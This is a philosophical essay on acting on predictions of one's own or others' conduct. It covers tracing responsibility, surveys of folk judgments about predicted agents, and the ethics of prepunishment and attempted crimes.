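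*Actualists* hold that what he ought to do now depends on what he would do later, so he ought to decline because he would not write the review. *Possibilists* hold that it depends on the best he could do over the whole period, so he ought to accept because he could accept and write the review. But possibilists are then telling him to accept even though they know this will lead to the worst outcome, while actualists seem to let his laziness release him from a duty that a more diligent person would have. White quotes David Enoch's example of someone who is told that he ought to save a drowning child and replies, "but I'm not gonna", which does nothing to rebut the claim that he ought to.

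Part of this objection fails because an actualist can agree that being unwilling to save the child now doesn't excuse a person from doing it. The professor's case differs because his unwillingness lies in the future, and he may be unable to change it today. He can still be criticized for being someone who can't trust himself with a deadline. So he can be right to decline even though he should have been able to accept.

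He may also be able to raise p. Suppose that promising a colleague $500 if the review is late would raise his chance of writing it to 0.7, but that the worry would reduce the value of accepting by 1. Accepting would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, compared with 5 for declining. In general, if a precaution reduces the value of accepting by c, accepting is better than declining when the precaution raises his chance above (5 + c)/10. A professor who cites his record as a reason for declining should therefore also consider whether he could improve on it.

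White thinks expected value alone allows too much. His example is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has told Pierre something embarrassing, and he will almost certainly give it away eventually, so he decides to tell it now, when it will get a laugh. If his forecast is right, the secret will come out either way and this way somebody benefits, but he is plainly betraying his friend.

To explain what Pierre does wrong, White compares the best course, a second-best one and the worst one. You may choose the second-best course because you expect that you would otherwise end up with the worst, but only for reasons that do not conflict with the best. When you email your mother, you do it to spare her feelings, which is also why a kind phone call would have been best. Pierre wants a laugh, but his duty to keep the secret already outweighed that. His forecast gives him no new reason to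 tell, only a temptation to drop his reasons for keeping quiet. White calls this restriction on reasons an *anti-opportunism constraint* because it stops people from treating their own faults as an opportunity.

The professor passes this test if he declines so that the book gets a prompt review, but not if he declines to get a free week, which was never a good enough reason to turn the job down. The bookkeeper would fail it if she decided she might as well take the money on the tenth, in time for the sales, because she was bound to take it by the end of the month anyway.

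White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. Saving the money doesn't conflict with quitting, so the constraint allows it. But keeping the cigarettes in the house makes a relapse more likely. White suggests that such a person should put improving her chances of success ahead of reducing the cost of failure, though he doesn't commit to a rule.

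Schwenkler and Bierson explain Pierre's mistake differently. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, they distinguish considerations about good and bad results from rules, rights and promises, which limit what we may consider doing. Someone on a diet can sensibly eat a small snack now to avoid raiding the vending machine later, because a diet aims at a result. But if you are keeping a religious fast, you can't break it on the grounds that you will probably break it later anyway. Similarly, the professor can weigh his record before he accepts, but once he has promised the review, he can't drop it for a more interesting project that he is more likely to finish.

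The two accounts seem to disagree about a bookkeeper who takes $1,000 today because she expects that otherwise she will take $4,000 next week. White's constraint doesn't rule this out, because her aim of limiting the client's loss doesn't conflict with honesty. He could still say that her reason is too weak, especially if she could give up her password instead. Schwenkler and Bierson would rule it out. They argue that you may not steal a small thing to keep yourself from stealing a larger one later, just as you may not do so to prevent someone else's larger theft. Their verdict is more plausible here, because the money belongs to the client whatever she expects to do. They allow exceptions when the stakes are high. For example, a man with a gambling addiction may break his promise to attend a friend's party when he learns that it will be in a casino and that his family could lose everything.

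Hieronymi accepts most of White's diagnosis but thinks Pierre is behaving badly rather than in bad faith, since he never pretends that the betrayal isn't his own choice. In her view, using a forecast of your own decisions is not wrong in itself. A person may decide to become a whistleblower partly because she is sure that her nerve will hold, and that isn't evasive. The problem in the other cases is that what you expect to do differs from what you think you should do, so you cannot count on yourself. Hieronymi recommends defying the forecast, as Oedipus tried to do after he heard that he would kill his father, when your resolve is strong and the threat comes from outside. But the professor has reason to doubt his resolve, and if he accepts in a burst of determination, the editor will probably suffer for it.

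### Failures that trace back to an earlier choice

Suppose the professor accepts anyway and the review never appears. He is to blame for not writing it, since he could have worked on it on any of the days in between. He is also to blame for accepting, because he knew what would probably happen. In other cases, a person can no longer prevent the failure when it happens, so any blame has to rest on what he did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him for the crash because he chose to drink when he was going to drive. Philosophers call it *tracing* when they derive a person's responsibility for a later failure from an earlier choice for which he was responsible.

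The earlier choice has to meet the epistemic condition, which requires that the person could have foreseen the outcome. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, a manager who lays off his employees with casual cruelty. He is like this because at fifteen he decided to become more like the jerks at his school, who seemed to do better with girls. Most people would hold him responsible for how he treats his employees, but a boy of fifteen could hardly have foreseen that his plan would lead to this. Vargas thinks that many of our habits and traits have a similar history. If he is right, we must either drop the requirement or excuse many people whom we now blame.

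John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas describes the outcome in too much detail. The young Jeff couldn't foresee this particular layoff, but he could foresee that if he turned himself into a jerk, he would treat people badly. They argue that this is enough to make him responsible for treating people badly now. The reply is convincing in Jeff's case, but it needs some limit on how vague the description may be. Almost anyone can foresee that "something bad" might come of a choice, so without a limit, people would be responsible for nearly every bad result of their choices.

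This difficulty largely disappears when someone has foreseen the particular kind of failure. In March 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure while driving in Buffalo, New York, and his car ran onto the sidewalk and killed four children. Prosecutors charged him with criminal negligence in driving, and he objected that the indictment did not describe a crime. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that it did. Decina could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew that he might have one at any time, and he had chosen to drive alone. The court said that a driver who has a heart attack without warning is in an altogether different position.

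A jury convicted Decina, but a lower appeals court ordered a new trial because a doctor had testified about what Decina told him in confidence, and the highest court agreed. People sometimes mistakenly cite the case as if the court had upheld the conviction. Judge Charles Desmond would have dismissed the indictment, arguing that nobody can be reckless while unconscious. The majority answered that Decina was conscious when he set out. On this reading, he can be accountable for the deaths without being responsible for anything he did during the seizure, because he risked causing them when he started the car.

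Decina did not need to think that a seizure was likely on that particular afternoon. How probable a failure must be before a person has to guard against it depends on what it would cost. Suppose that failing to write the review were worth −1,000 instead of 0. The professor should then accept only if

10p − 1,000(1 − p) > 5,

which means that p must be above about 0.995. Even if he were 99% sure of himself, he ought to decline. Someone with epilepsy may be almost certain that any given trip will pass without a seizure and still have a duty to let another person drive.

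This duty depends on having some way to avoid the danger. A driver who feels his first seizure coming on while crossing a bridge might brake, switch on his hazard lights and still hit another car. He foresaw the collision by a few seconds, but he did everything he could in that time, so he has an excuse. He is excused because he lost control of the car through no fault of his own, not because he predicted the collision. He would have the same excuse if the seizure had come without warning.

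If a person has more time, the same knowledge counts against them, just as the auditor's warning would count against the bookkeeper if she did nothing about it. It counts against them even more if, like Pierre, they treat the forecast as permission to do what it predicts.

She might try to avoid the extra blame by never thinking about what she is likely to do. This would work only if her ignorance were innocent, and a person who avoids learning about her own weaknesses has no better excuse than the man at the gym who threw away the staff booklet unread. People's forecasts about themselves are also prone to wishful thinking (researchers have begun to measure how well language models predict their own behavior). Someone who sincerely overestimated her self-control is less to blame than someone who expected to fail.

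Suppose instead that the bookkeeper tells her manager she doesn't trust herself with the account. He laughs and leaves her in charge of it, and on the twentieth she takes the money. She is still to blame, because nothing prevented her from closing the file. But by warning him, she gave the firm a chance to protect its client, and the manager is now also at fault.

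## How ordinary people judge predicted agents

Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate often claim that common sense supports them. Since the mid-2000s, experimenters have tested this claim by telling people stories about a predicted agent and asking whether the agent was free, responsible or to blame.

### A voter in a brain scanner

Sam Harris, a critic of free will, imagined a scanner that reveals people's decisions before they are aware of making them. According to Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, he hoped it would help readers see that free will is an illusion. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested similar stories on ordinary people in three experiments. The first compared a scanner that could only predict decisions with one that also let scientists alter them. The second stressed that the mind is physical,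 and the third suggested that it isn't by replacing the scanner with mind readers. The results were similar each time. Most people called the person in the story free and responsible when her decisions were only predicted, but not when they were manipulated.

In one such story, by Nahmias and Thompson, Jill agrees to wear a lightweight cap for a month. The cap shows neuroscientists all her brain activity, and they predict every decision she makes with 100% accuracy before she is aware of it. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. On election day they see that she is about to vote for Green for governor, and she does. The analysis included answers from 122 students who read a version in which the scientists can't affect what she does. Another 166 people read a version in which the scientists can alter her decisions without her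 noticing, and they alter one of her two votes.

| What the scientists did | Did she vote of her own free will? | Was she responsible for her vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted it and could not have altered it | 91% yes | 90% yes |
| Predicted it and could have altered it | 74% yes | 83% yes |
| Altered it | 80% no | 74% no |

The case in the middle row resembles Frankfurt's story about Black, who stands ready to intervene but never does. Most people agreed with Frankfurt that the agent is still responsible, although the scientists' power to interfere made some of them less willing to call her free.

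Nahmias and Thompson think people excuse an agent when they believe that something other than her own reasons fully caused what she did. Only 21% agreed that Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did when scientists merely predicted her behavior, compared with 59% when the scientists altered her vote. People who agreed with statements like this were much more likely to deny that she was free and responsible. They may be excusing Jill because they think the scientists bypassed her reasoning altogether, which makes the result hard to apply to Pereboom's Plum, whose manipulators act through his reasoning.

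### Whether people accepted the story

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people called Jill free only because they had changed the story in their minds. They borrowed the idea from an older experiment in which people heard that God answered two prayers. The participants later recalled that God had finished with one prayer before turning to the other. This was not in the story, and they agreed elsewhere in the study that God can do two things at once. Rose and colleagues call it *importing* when readers add something a story leaves open, and *intruding* when they add something that contradicts the story.

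In their first experiment, Rose and colleagues used the original wording and analyzed 102 people's answers. Of those who read the prediction story, 94% said Jill chose freely, while everyone who read the manipulation story said she did not. But 69% of the people who called the predicted Jill free also said she could have voted for someone else after the predictive brain pattern occurred. Of the same group, 81% said she could have voted differently once she became aware of how she was going to vote, 84% said she could have changed her mind at that point, and 60% gave such answers to all three questions. Among people who called the manipulated Jill unfree, only 12% thought she could have voted differently after the pattern. Rose and colleagues concluded that people were applying their usual belief that human choices are undetermined, even though the story stayed on the screen while they answered.

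The other five experiments tested this explanation:

- The second used seven-point scales instead of yes-or-no questions and found the same pattern.
- The third replaced the vote with pressing a button, in case people were influenced by the link between voting and a person's values. Here 97% called the predicted choice free, and about half of those people said both that Jill could have used her other hand once she was aware of her decision and that she could have changed her mind.
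- The fourth repeated the button story with seven-point scales.
- In the fifth, people rated whether someone with *exactly the same brain activity* as Jill could still have decided to use the other hand. The average was 5.2 out of 7 after the prediction story and 3.1 after the manipulation story.
- The sixth asked people to imagine re-creating the universe as it was just before Jill's decision, and to estimate the chance that she would use her other hand this time. After the prediction story, 69% gave an answer other than 0% or 100%, compared with 48% after the manipulation story.

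### What a defender can answer

Rose and colleagues assume that if the scientists' predictions are 100% accurate, Jill could not have done otherwise. This looks like the same scope error as claiming that the bookkeeper had to steal because the auditor knew she would. People who said Jill could have voted differently may have been thinking of her ordinary abilities, in which case they did not contradict the story.

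The third experiment also gives a defender some support. Only 24% of those who called the button press free said that Jill could have used her other hand after the brain pattern had occurred, no more than the 29% in the manipulation group. So most people who called her choice free did not give the supposedly mistaken answer. The fifth experiment is harder to explain away, because participants were told to hold her brain activity fixed.

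The sixth was partly meant to answer another objection, that by "free" people mean only that nobody forced Jill, so its question was about chances and did not mention freedom. But nothing in the story required the re-created universe to unfold in the same way, so an answer of, say, 30% did not contradict the story. Rose and colleagues accept this and count such answers as importing. The comparison with manipulation is also doubtful, since people might reasonably have wondered whether the scientists would choose the other hand this time.

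Rose and colleagues also used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to argue that judging Jill free leads people to misread the story, rather than the reverse. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews an earlier dispute in which Rose and Nichols themselves objected that this method cannot establish which judgment causes the other. That objection seems to apply here too.

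If Rose and colleagues are right about the misreading, it would undermine the claim that ordinary people are compatibilists, because we would not know what they think of an agent who has no undetermined alternatives. But it would not show that people regard a correct prediction as an excuse. If they call Jill free because they think another choice was still open to her, they believe that someone can be predicted and still have a choice.

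### When a computer makes the prediction

In another story, a supercomputer deduces from all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world in 2150 that Jeremy Hall, who will be born twenty years later, will rob a bank at 6:00 p.m. on January 26, 2195. He robs the bank at that time. When Nahmias and three colleagues first used the story in 2005, 76% of participants said that Jeremy acted of his own free will and 83% said that he was morally responsible.

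In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) returned to the supercomputer story with a larger sample of 1,296 participants. Participants read either that story or one about a universe that is repeatedly re-created and must unfold the same way each time. They then estimated the chance that the agent would do something different. Half of those who had read about a particular act, such as the robbery, answered above zero. Of all the participants who had read about a human being and answered zero, only 39% called him free.

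This question is better than the earlier ones because it doesn't contain the word "could". A defender might still say people meant that Jeremy would have acted differently if something earlier had been different. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply that, in this sense, there is always a chance of anything. People would then have to say the same of a robot, and they were less willing to do so. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that most participants judged free will and responsibility incompatible with determinism after a study drew their attention to the difference between this conditional ability and an unconditional one.

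The 39% figure should be read with some caution, though. The scale ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so a person who left the slider at 2 counted as having misunderstood. Dropping everyone who answered above zero may also leave a sample already inclined to see people as unfree. And the figure is about freedom rather than blame, and Inarimori and colleagues note that people's answers about the two can differ.

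People seem to see prediction as less of a threat to freedom and responsibility than determinism. In the same study, participants gave higher ratings of both after the supercomputer story than after the story of the repeating universe. Nadelhoffer and colleagues suggest that this is because everyone has seen reliable forecasts fail. A result from a story without a predictor also fits this pattern. Inarimori and colleagues describe twins, Fred and Barney, whose genes and upbringing completely cause their beliefs and values. Only 60% of participants blamed Fred for doing something wrong, whereas 83% had blamed Jeremy, although the stories differ in other ways.

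Many people hold an agent responsible even when the predictor is God. In an experiment by Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan, participants read a story in which a man kills his wife and God's knowledge makes it impossible for him not to. On average, they still called him free and responsible. When later researchers added that the man's mental states had no effect on what he did, most participants no longer called him free and responsible. This fits Nahmias and Thompson's view that people care mainly about whether an agent acts on his own reasons.

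### Confusion or conflicting intuitions

People may not understand determinism well enough for their answers in any of these studies to mean much. Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, gave 556 people one of seven stories from earlier experiments, including the one about Jeremy, and tested whether they could draw three correct inferences from it. Only 3% drew all three, and 34% drew none.

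Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, doubts that better stories are the solution. When people read about a deterministic universe, they often say that a person there would act the same way even if her beliefs and values were different. Most philosophers regard this as a plain mistake, but Knobe thinks it shows what people really believe, because they don't say the same about computers, whose output they think would still depend on data and code. They also think a person in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one.

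In a discussion below the article, Samuel Murray replied that some people agree both that a person will do something "no matter what" and that there is a slight chance he will choose not to. Murray takes this as evidence that people without philosophical training have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but unlike philosophers don't spend decades trying to resolve them. Both admit that inconsistent answers alone don't show who is right.

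Prediction is more familiar than determinism, since almost everyone has correctly guessed what a friend would do. People's answers about the auditor and the bookkeeper might therefore be more reliable than their answers about repeating universes.

### Robots and bail algorithms

Nadelhoffer and colleagues also told some participants that a robot, rather than Jeremy, robbed the bank or saved a child from a fire. Participants rated the robot as less free and less responsible than Jeremy, although the predictor was equally accurate for both. So if people judge the purchasing agent more leniently than the bookkeeper, it is probably because of what they believe about software, not how well the engineer predicted the agent.

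But people do not always blame machines less. Lima and colleagues used the cases of 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed each participant eight of them. An AI program had handled four of the cases and a human judge the other four. The program or judge only advised on bail in one study and decided it in the other. Participants then rated statements such as "The AI program should be blamed" on a seven-point scale. In neither study did they assign significantly different levels of blame, causal responsibility or liability to programs and humans. But they thought humans had more of the authority, skill and duty that the job requires, and they praised human judges more than programs for decisions, though not for advice.

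Similar blame ratings don't necessarily mean that people saw the program as a wrongdoer. Blame and liability had the lowest ratings for both humans and programs, so the blame ratings may have been similar partly because people were reluctant to blame either. People agreed most that the adviser or decision-maker should justify what it had done, and they expected this of programs almost as much as of humans. In Shoemaker's terms, they seem readier to treat software as answerable than as accountable. In addition, the program in this study was the predictor, not the predicted agent.

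### What surveys can settle

Surveys can show what people ordinarily mean by "free" and "responsible", provided they understand the questions. Inarimori and colleagues explain that this affects who has to provide an argument. If most people think a predicted agent can be responsible, a philosopher who disagrees should explain why that view is wrong and what led people to it. The majority could still be wrong, though. If 90% of people hold Jill responsible, we learn how they use the word, but this doesn't establish that punishing someone like her would be fair.

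*Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?* (Maoz, Sita and colleagues, 2019) summarizes earlier studies in which neuroscientific evidence led mock jurors to list more reasons for leniency and made them less likely to choose a life sentence. It then tests whether the wording of such evidence matters. Some participants read that a driver's brain made him have aggressive feelings, and others read simply that he had them. In the first experiment, with 609 people, the brain wording slightly lowered ratings of his guilt, from 4.56 to 4.28 out of 7. The effect disappeared in two larger experiments, one with 1,794 people and a different crime, and the other an exact repetition with 1,810. Wording that blames the brain may therefore add little to whatever effect the evidence itself has. Online participants who read a few sentences alone are also a poor guide to how twelve jurors will judge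 a defendant after hearing a whole trial, when they must agree on a verdict.

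## Punishing a predicted crime before it happens

Most people who read about Jeremy Hall blamed him for robbing the bank, although a computer had predicted the robbery before he was born. If they were right to blame him, anyone who trusted the computer knew for decades that he would deserve punishment. This raises the question of why the police should have waited for the robbery.

Christopher New raised this question in 1992 with a story that Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells. Algy, a motorist in Alaska, intends to break the speed limit on a remote highway at 10:31 the next morning, and a traffic policeman named Ben knows that he will. Radar will record the offense, but the police could not reach the place for several hours. Algy tells Ben by radio that he will pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket now, but will leave the country if Ben waits. Ben writes a ticket dated the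 next day and cashes a check from Algy's wife. At 10:31 the next morning, Algy speeds. New concluded that there may be room in morality for *prepunishment*, and that perhaps only our ignorance of the future stops us from practicing it.

New argued mainly from retributivism, the view that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it. On this view, a crime upsets a moral balance and punishment restores it, but New thought this didn't require the crime to come first. He compared punishment to payment for goods, which can come before or after delivery.

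Some details of the story make the ticket easier to accept than it should be. A fine that Algy has asked for looks like the price of permission to speed, so Kaiserman changes the story so that Ben arrests Algy against his will and jails him for a night. Kaiserman keeps New's assumption that Ben will have no chance to punish Algy afterward. Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, warns that this assumption may distort our judgment too. There could be a good general reason against punishing people in advance that is overridden when the only alternative is no punishment at all.

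### Punishment and prevention

Suppose the auditor had taken his prediction to the police on the first of the month and they had believed him. If they had jailed the bookkeeper for two weeks, she would still have been free to steal the $4,000 on the twentieth. Jailing her for the whole month would have prevented the theft. They could also have prevented it without punishing anyone by telling the firm to require a second signature.

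Kaiserman counts only the two-week sentence as prepunishment. He accepts that the state may sometimes detain people to prevent harm, but if the detention works, there is no crime to punish. Saul Smilansky, a leading critic of New, calls both jail sentences prepunishment. On either definition, a retributivist should find the month in jail worse than the two weeks, as Yaffe explains, even though the longer sentence saves the client's money. A bookkeeper who goes on to steal at least comes to deserve the time she has served, but if jail keeps her from stealing, she never deserves it and is in the same position as any other innocent person in prison.

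Purely preventive detention, by contrast, fails in its purpose if it doesn't stop the theft. Officials who claim to punish and prevent at once are therefore in an awkward position, because the more effectively detention prevents crime, the less there is to punish.

### A chance to refrain

Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that a future offender still has a "window of moral opportunity" in which she may decide against the crime. He argued that if we punish her during that time, we fail to respect her as someone capable of not offending.

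New answered a year later that prepunishment does respect her capacities, because it acknowledges how she will use them. He thought that if we know she won't change her mind, waiting is an empty gesture. He added that when someone like Algy has announced what he will do, we respect him by taking him at his word. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) finds this persuasive, since waiting for Algy to change his mind seems to assume that his will is weak. But the argument fits Algy better than the bookkeeper, who may not have decided anything by the first of the month and might be relieved if the auditor was wrong.

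Kaiserman grants that Algy can still keep to the speed limit, at least in Lewis's sense, where we hold only some of the facts fixed. He denies that this makes Algy innocent in any way that matters. Suppose Algy owned a time machine that he was never going to use. In the same sense, he could go back and burn his car before he ever sped in it, but nobody would think this made it wrong to punish him for speeding last year. However, the law never required Algy to go back and undo his offenses, while it does require him to keep to the speed limit tomorrow, and he has not yet broken that requirement.

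Smilansky's objection also needs some refinement, because the bookkeeper gets out of jail on the fifteenth, after a two-week sentence, and still has the opportunity to leave the account alone. His complaint must be that the police have treated her choice as already made.

Smilansky (2007), in *Determinism and prepunishment*, argued that compatibilists have no principled objection to punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed. If determinism is true and we can predict everything people do, a bookkeeper who is going to steal will still do so of her own free will, as compatibilists understand it, and will deserve blame. Since we know that she won't change her mind, we have no reason to wait until she steals before punishing her. On this argument, determinism would leave compatibilists unable to reject a practice that most people find abhorrent, even though they often say that determinism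 would make no difference to morality.

Stephen Kearns replied that prepunishment is "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody" (quoted in Smilansky, 2008, *Prepunishment for compatibilists*). According to Shatsky (2013), in *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment*, one of Kearns's reasons is that the punishment might cause the crime. An innocent woman may come out of jail so angry that she commits the offense we jailed her for. Smilansky responded by limiting his claim to people who fully intend to offend and will do so whether or not we punish them first.

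Kearns doubted that even a perfect predictor would know this much. Kaiserman finds such knowledge ordinary, since you may well know that a friend will cycle to work tomorrow whether or not you watch the football tonight. But jailing the bookkeeper is much more likely to change what she does than your watching the football is to change how your friend gets to work. The auditor used his ten years of experience to predict what she would do if everyone left her alone, and he would need a new forecast once she had spent two weeks in jail for something she hadn't done.

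Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism*, argues that the problem comes from predictability, not determinism. In her example, determinism is false and people have libertarian free will, but the police can travel in time. They visit next week, watch Smith commit a crime, and come back to punish him today. Smith could still decide not to commit it, in the libertarian's sense of "could", but the police know that he won't. So libertarians also have to explain why the police should wait. Time travel is far-fetched, but Beebee thinks perfect prediction is almost as far-fetched, even in a deterministic world.

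Ryan Lake reaches a similar conclusion by asking what Smilansky means when he says that waiting would be pointless. If Smilansky means that Algy *won't* change his mind, libertarians face the same problem whenever they know what someone will do. On Kane's theory, for example, Algy's settled character could determine that he speeds. If Smilansky means that Algy *can't* change his mind, many compatibilists will disagree, because they think people can do otherwise even if determinism is true. Either way, compatibilists are no worse off than libertarians. This seems right, and it suggests we should look outside the free will debate for what is wrong with prepunishment.

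### Deserving it in advance

Kaiserman questions the natural objection that prepunishment punishes the innocent. He points out that Algy already intends to speed and will do so. Algy is therefore innocent only in the sense that he has not sped yet, and Kaiserman asks why that should matter.

Kaiserman challenges the common assumption that we deserve things only for what we have already done. He describes a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission and seems to deserve praise before he sets out. The praise seems to be for the mission rather than for volunteering, because if he backs out at the last minute, many people would feel that he had never deserved it, however sincere he had been. New had used a similar example, in which the Japanese government honors kamikaze pilots before they fly. Some retributivists also think that a person's rewards and punishments need only match her conduct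 over her whole life, in which case it makes no difference whether they come before or after it.

These examples show that we sometimes treat people as deserving something before they have acted, but the examples all involve benefits. We can tolerate occasionally giving a medal to a man who then loses his nerve. We are normally much more careful about harming people, and if the bookkeeper is punished and then leaves the money alone, nobody can give her back the two weeks she lost.

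Shatsky sets out another objection, from Michael Robinson. Punishing someone for a crime partly means treating her as having committed it, and we should treat someone as having done something only if she has. Robinson gives the example of a man who knows that his father will die of a heart attack in five years, and who obviously shouldn't bury him in the backyard tomorrow. Shatsky answers that we rightly treat a dying friend differently before she dies. This is true, but it seems to support Robinson, because we treat her as someone who is going to die and not as a corpse. Similarly, the auditor may watch the bookkeeper closely because he expects her to steal, but his expectation doesn't entitle him to treat her as if she already had.

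Roy Sorensen thinks the crime has to be a cause of the verdict. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) retells his story of Judge Farsighted, who convicts a woman of an attack she will make on him after her release because she resents the sentence. When she attacks him, he sets her free because she has already served her time.

Kaiserman agrees that a case like this is absurd, but he attributes the absurdity to the judge's reasoning. The judge can foresee the attack only if he already knows that he will sentence her, so he has nothing left to decide. If an oracle had told him about the attack without mentioning its cause, the outcome would be tragic but not absurd.

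He also thinks Sorensen's rule would exclude good evidence. Suppose a witness testifies that the defendant announced the day before a killing that she would commit it. The defendant's intention caused both the killing and the testimony. The killing did not cause the testimony, yet a court may rely on it. Algy's intention to speed could likewise cause both his offense and Ben's evidence of it. This criticism is fair, but in an ordinary murder trial somebody has already died, and the announcement only helps the court decide who is responsible. For a future crime, the court would also need the announcement to establish that there will be a crime at all.

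### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Punishment is also supposed to deter people. Kaiserman divides those who will commit a given crime, such as murder, into four groups by whether the authorities could convict them before the crime and whether they could convict them after it. The probabilities below are invented and represent a man's estimates of his chances of being in each group if he committed a murder.

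| Group | Could the authorities convict him before? | Could they convict him afterward? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | p₁ = 0.1 |
| 2 | Yes | No | p₂ = 0.2 |
| 3 | No | Yes | p₃ = 0.4 |
| 4 | No | No | p₄ = 0.3 |

If the law allows punishment only after the crime, he should think that his chance of being punished is

p₁ + p₃ = 0.5.

Now suppose the authorities also punish group 2 in advance, because they will have no later opportunity. His chance of punishment rises to

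p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 0.7.

The objection is that the extra threat disappears just when it matters. A man with his finger on the trigger knows that nobody has punished him for this murder yet, so he is safe from prepunishment. Kaiserman accepts this but points out that the man has also learned that he is not in group 2. His chance of punishment is now

(p₁ + p₃) / (p₁ + p₃ + p₄) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625,

which is still higher than 0.5. He has more to fear because he can rule out one of the groups that would escape punishment after the crime.

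However, the authorities could give him the same information without jailing anyone. They could write to everyone in group 2, saying that they expect a crime they won't be able to punish. A man who had received no letter would then put his chance of punishment at 0.625 too. Kaiserman concludes that deterrence at the last moment cannot justify prepunishment, but that earlier deterrence might. When people are choosing their friends or nursing a grudge, a 0.7 chance of punishment gives them more reason to be careful than a 0.5 chance, and gives parents and teachers more reason to keep a child out of trouble.

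*The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* describes a worse problem for a system that punishes *only* in advance. In its example, a company called MegaTech lets employees collect their own salaries from a vault on Fridays. On Mondays it predicts who would steal and fires them. An employee who reaches the vault on Friday knows that stealing cannot get her fired on the Monday before. If only fear of punishment keeps her honest, she would steal, so the company predicts this and fires her, even though ordinary punishment would have deterred her. A society that adopted this system would jail most of the people who now obey the law grudgingly.

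Kaiserman's proposal avoids this result because it keeps punishment after the crime wherever possible. The MegaTech article suggests instead letting the authorities act on a prediction only after the person has taken a substantial step toward the crime, such as buying a gun. The threat of prepunishment could then at least deter people from buying the gun.

### Repair, regret and knowledge

Victor Tadros holds that wrongdoers acquire a duty to make up for what they did, and that we may punish them because this duty includes bearing burdens that protect others from similar wrongs. On this view, prepunishment looks premature, because someone who hasn't yet done wrong has nothing to make up for. Kaiserman agrees that Algy has no such duty yet but thinks other people may act on the fact that he will have one. In his example, you know that a mafia enforcer is going to punch you tomorrow. Someone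 else is about to punch you now, and Kaiserman thinks you may pull the enforcer in front of you if that is the only way to avoid the blow.

He also appeals to contract law. If a supplier makes clear that it won't deliver next month, the buyer can often sue for damages now. But damages are compensation, and a supplier that pays early has not necessarily accepted any blame. The example therefore supports making people bear costs in advance more clearly than it supports condemning them then.

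Some philosophers think that punishment should bring the offender to regret the crime. Punishing Algy in advance might do this even if we know that he will speed anyway. Kaiserman imagines that Algy meets victims of road accidents while in custody and comes to see that speeding is wrong, but knows himself well enough to expect that one day he will be late for something and do it again. His regret could be sincere, since people often regret a weakness that they expect to give in to. But Algy can do something about a future act, unlike a past one. If he could sell the car or hand the keys to his wife and does neither, we may doubt how much he regrets it. If he does either, the prediction will probably be false.

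The remaining question is whether anyone could know enough to convict. Kaiserman thinks a person can know something without ruling out every possible error. If Algy has sped on the same road every day for twenty years and considers speeding part of who he is, Ben may know that Algy will speed tomorrow, even if nothing determines that he will. Such knowledge will be harder to get for future crimes than for past ones, because there are no fingerprints or eyewitnesses yet.

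A more serious difficulty is that anyone able to punish a future offender can usually stop her instead. While Ben is still considering whether to prevent the offense, he can't know that it will happen. Kaiserman answers that prevention may be too burdensome. Ben might have to watch Algy day and night for the rest of his life, which would be absurd for a speeding offense. Once Ben decides against doing so, he can be sure of the offense. This answer works for Algy but not for the bookkeeper, whose firm could easily prevent the offense by requiring a second signature. Kaiserman finds nothing wrong with prepunishment in principle, but he defends it only where the authorities know both that the crime will happen and that they can't justly punish it afterward. He expects such cases to be rare.

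### Attempted crimes

Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, argues that courts already do something like prepunishment when they convict people of attempted crimes. He compares two stories. In one, which follows Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report", mutants foresee that John will murder his former wife, Joan, and the police arrest him at home for "future murder". In the other, John's friends report that he is planning to kill her, and detectives follow him to her house and arrest him for attempted murder as he approaches it with a gun. Greene thinks the police have the same reason to arrest John in both stories, which is that he would otherwise have killed Joan. The evidence comes from different sources, but Greene holds that only its quality matters.

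Many American states base their law of attempt on the Model Penal Code. Under section 5.01, John is guilty of attempted murder if he intended to kill and took a "substantial step" toward doing so. That step could be lying in wait for the victim, breaking into the place where the crime is to happen, or carrying materials for it that have no lawful use in the circumstances. But he has a defense if he made a "complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". Turning back because the crime proved harder than he expected, or because somebody might catch him, is not a defense.

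On what Greene calls the *counterfactual* reading, the law punishes John for what he would have done, and the intention and the step are evidence of it. This easily explains the defense, because if John unloads the gun and drives home out of shame, he has shown that he would not have killed her. On the *actual* reading, the intention and the step are themselves the crime. John committed it before he turned back, but punishing him is no longer appropriate, perhaps because he already feels the remorse that punishment aims to produce. The law may also have good reason to reward people for turning back.

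Greene finds some further support for the counterfactual reading. In most places, prosecutors can charge conspiracy in addition to the completed crime, but they never do this with an attempt. The Code also grades attempts as seriously as the completed crime, except for the gravest felonies, such as murder. He admits that neither point settles the matter. His best evidence is that some jurisdictions replace the substantial step test with a counterfactual one, based on whether the defendant would probably have gone through with the crime if nobody had interrupted him.

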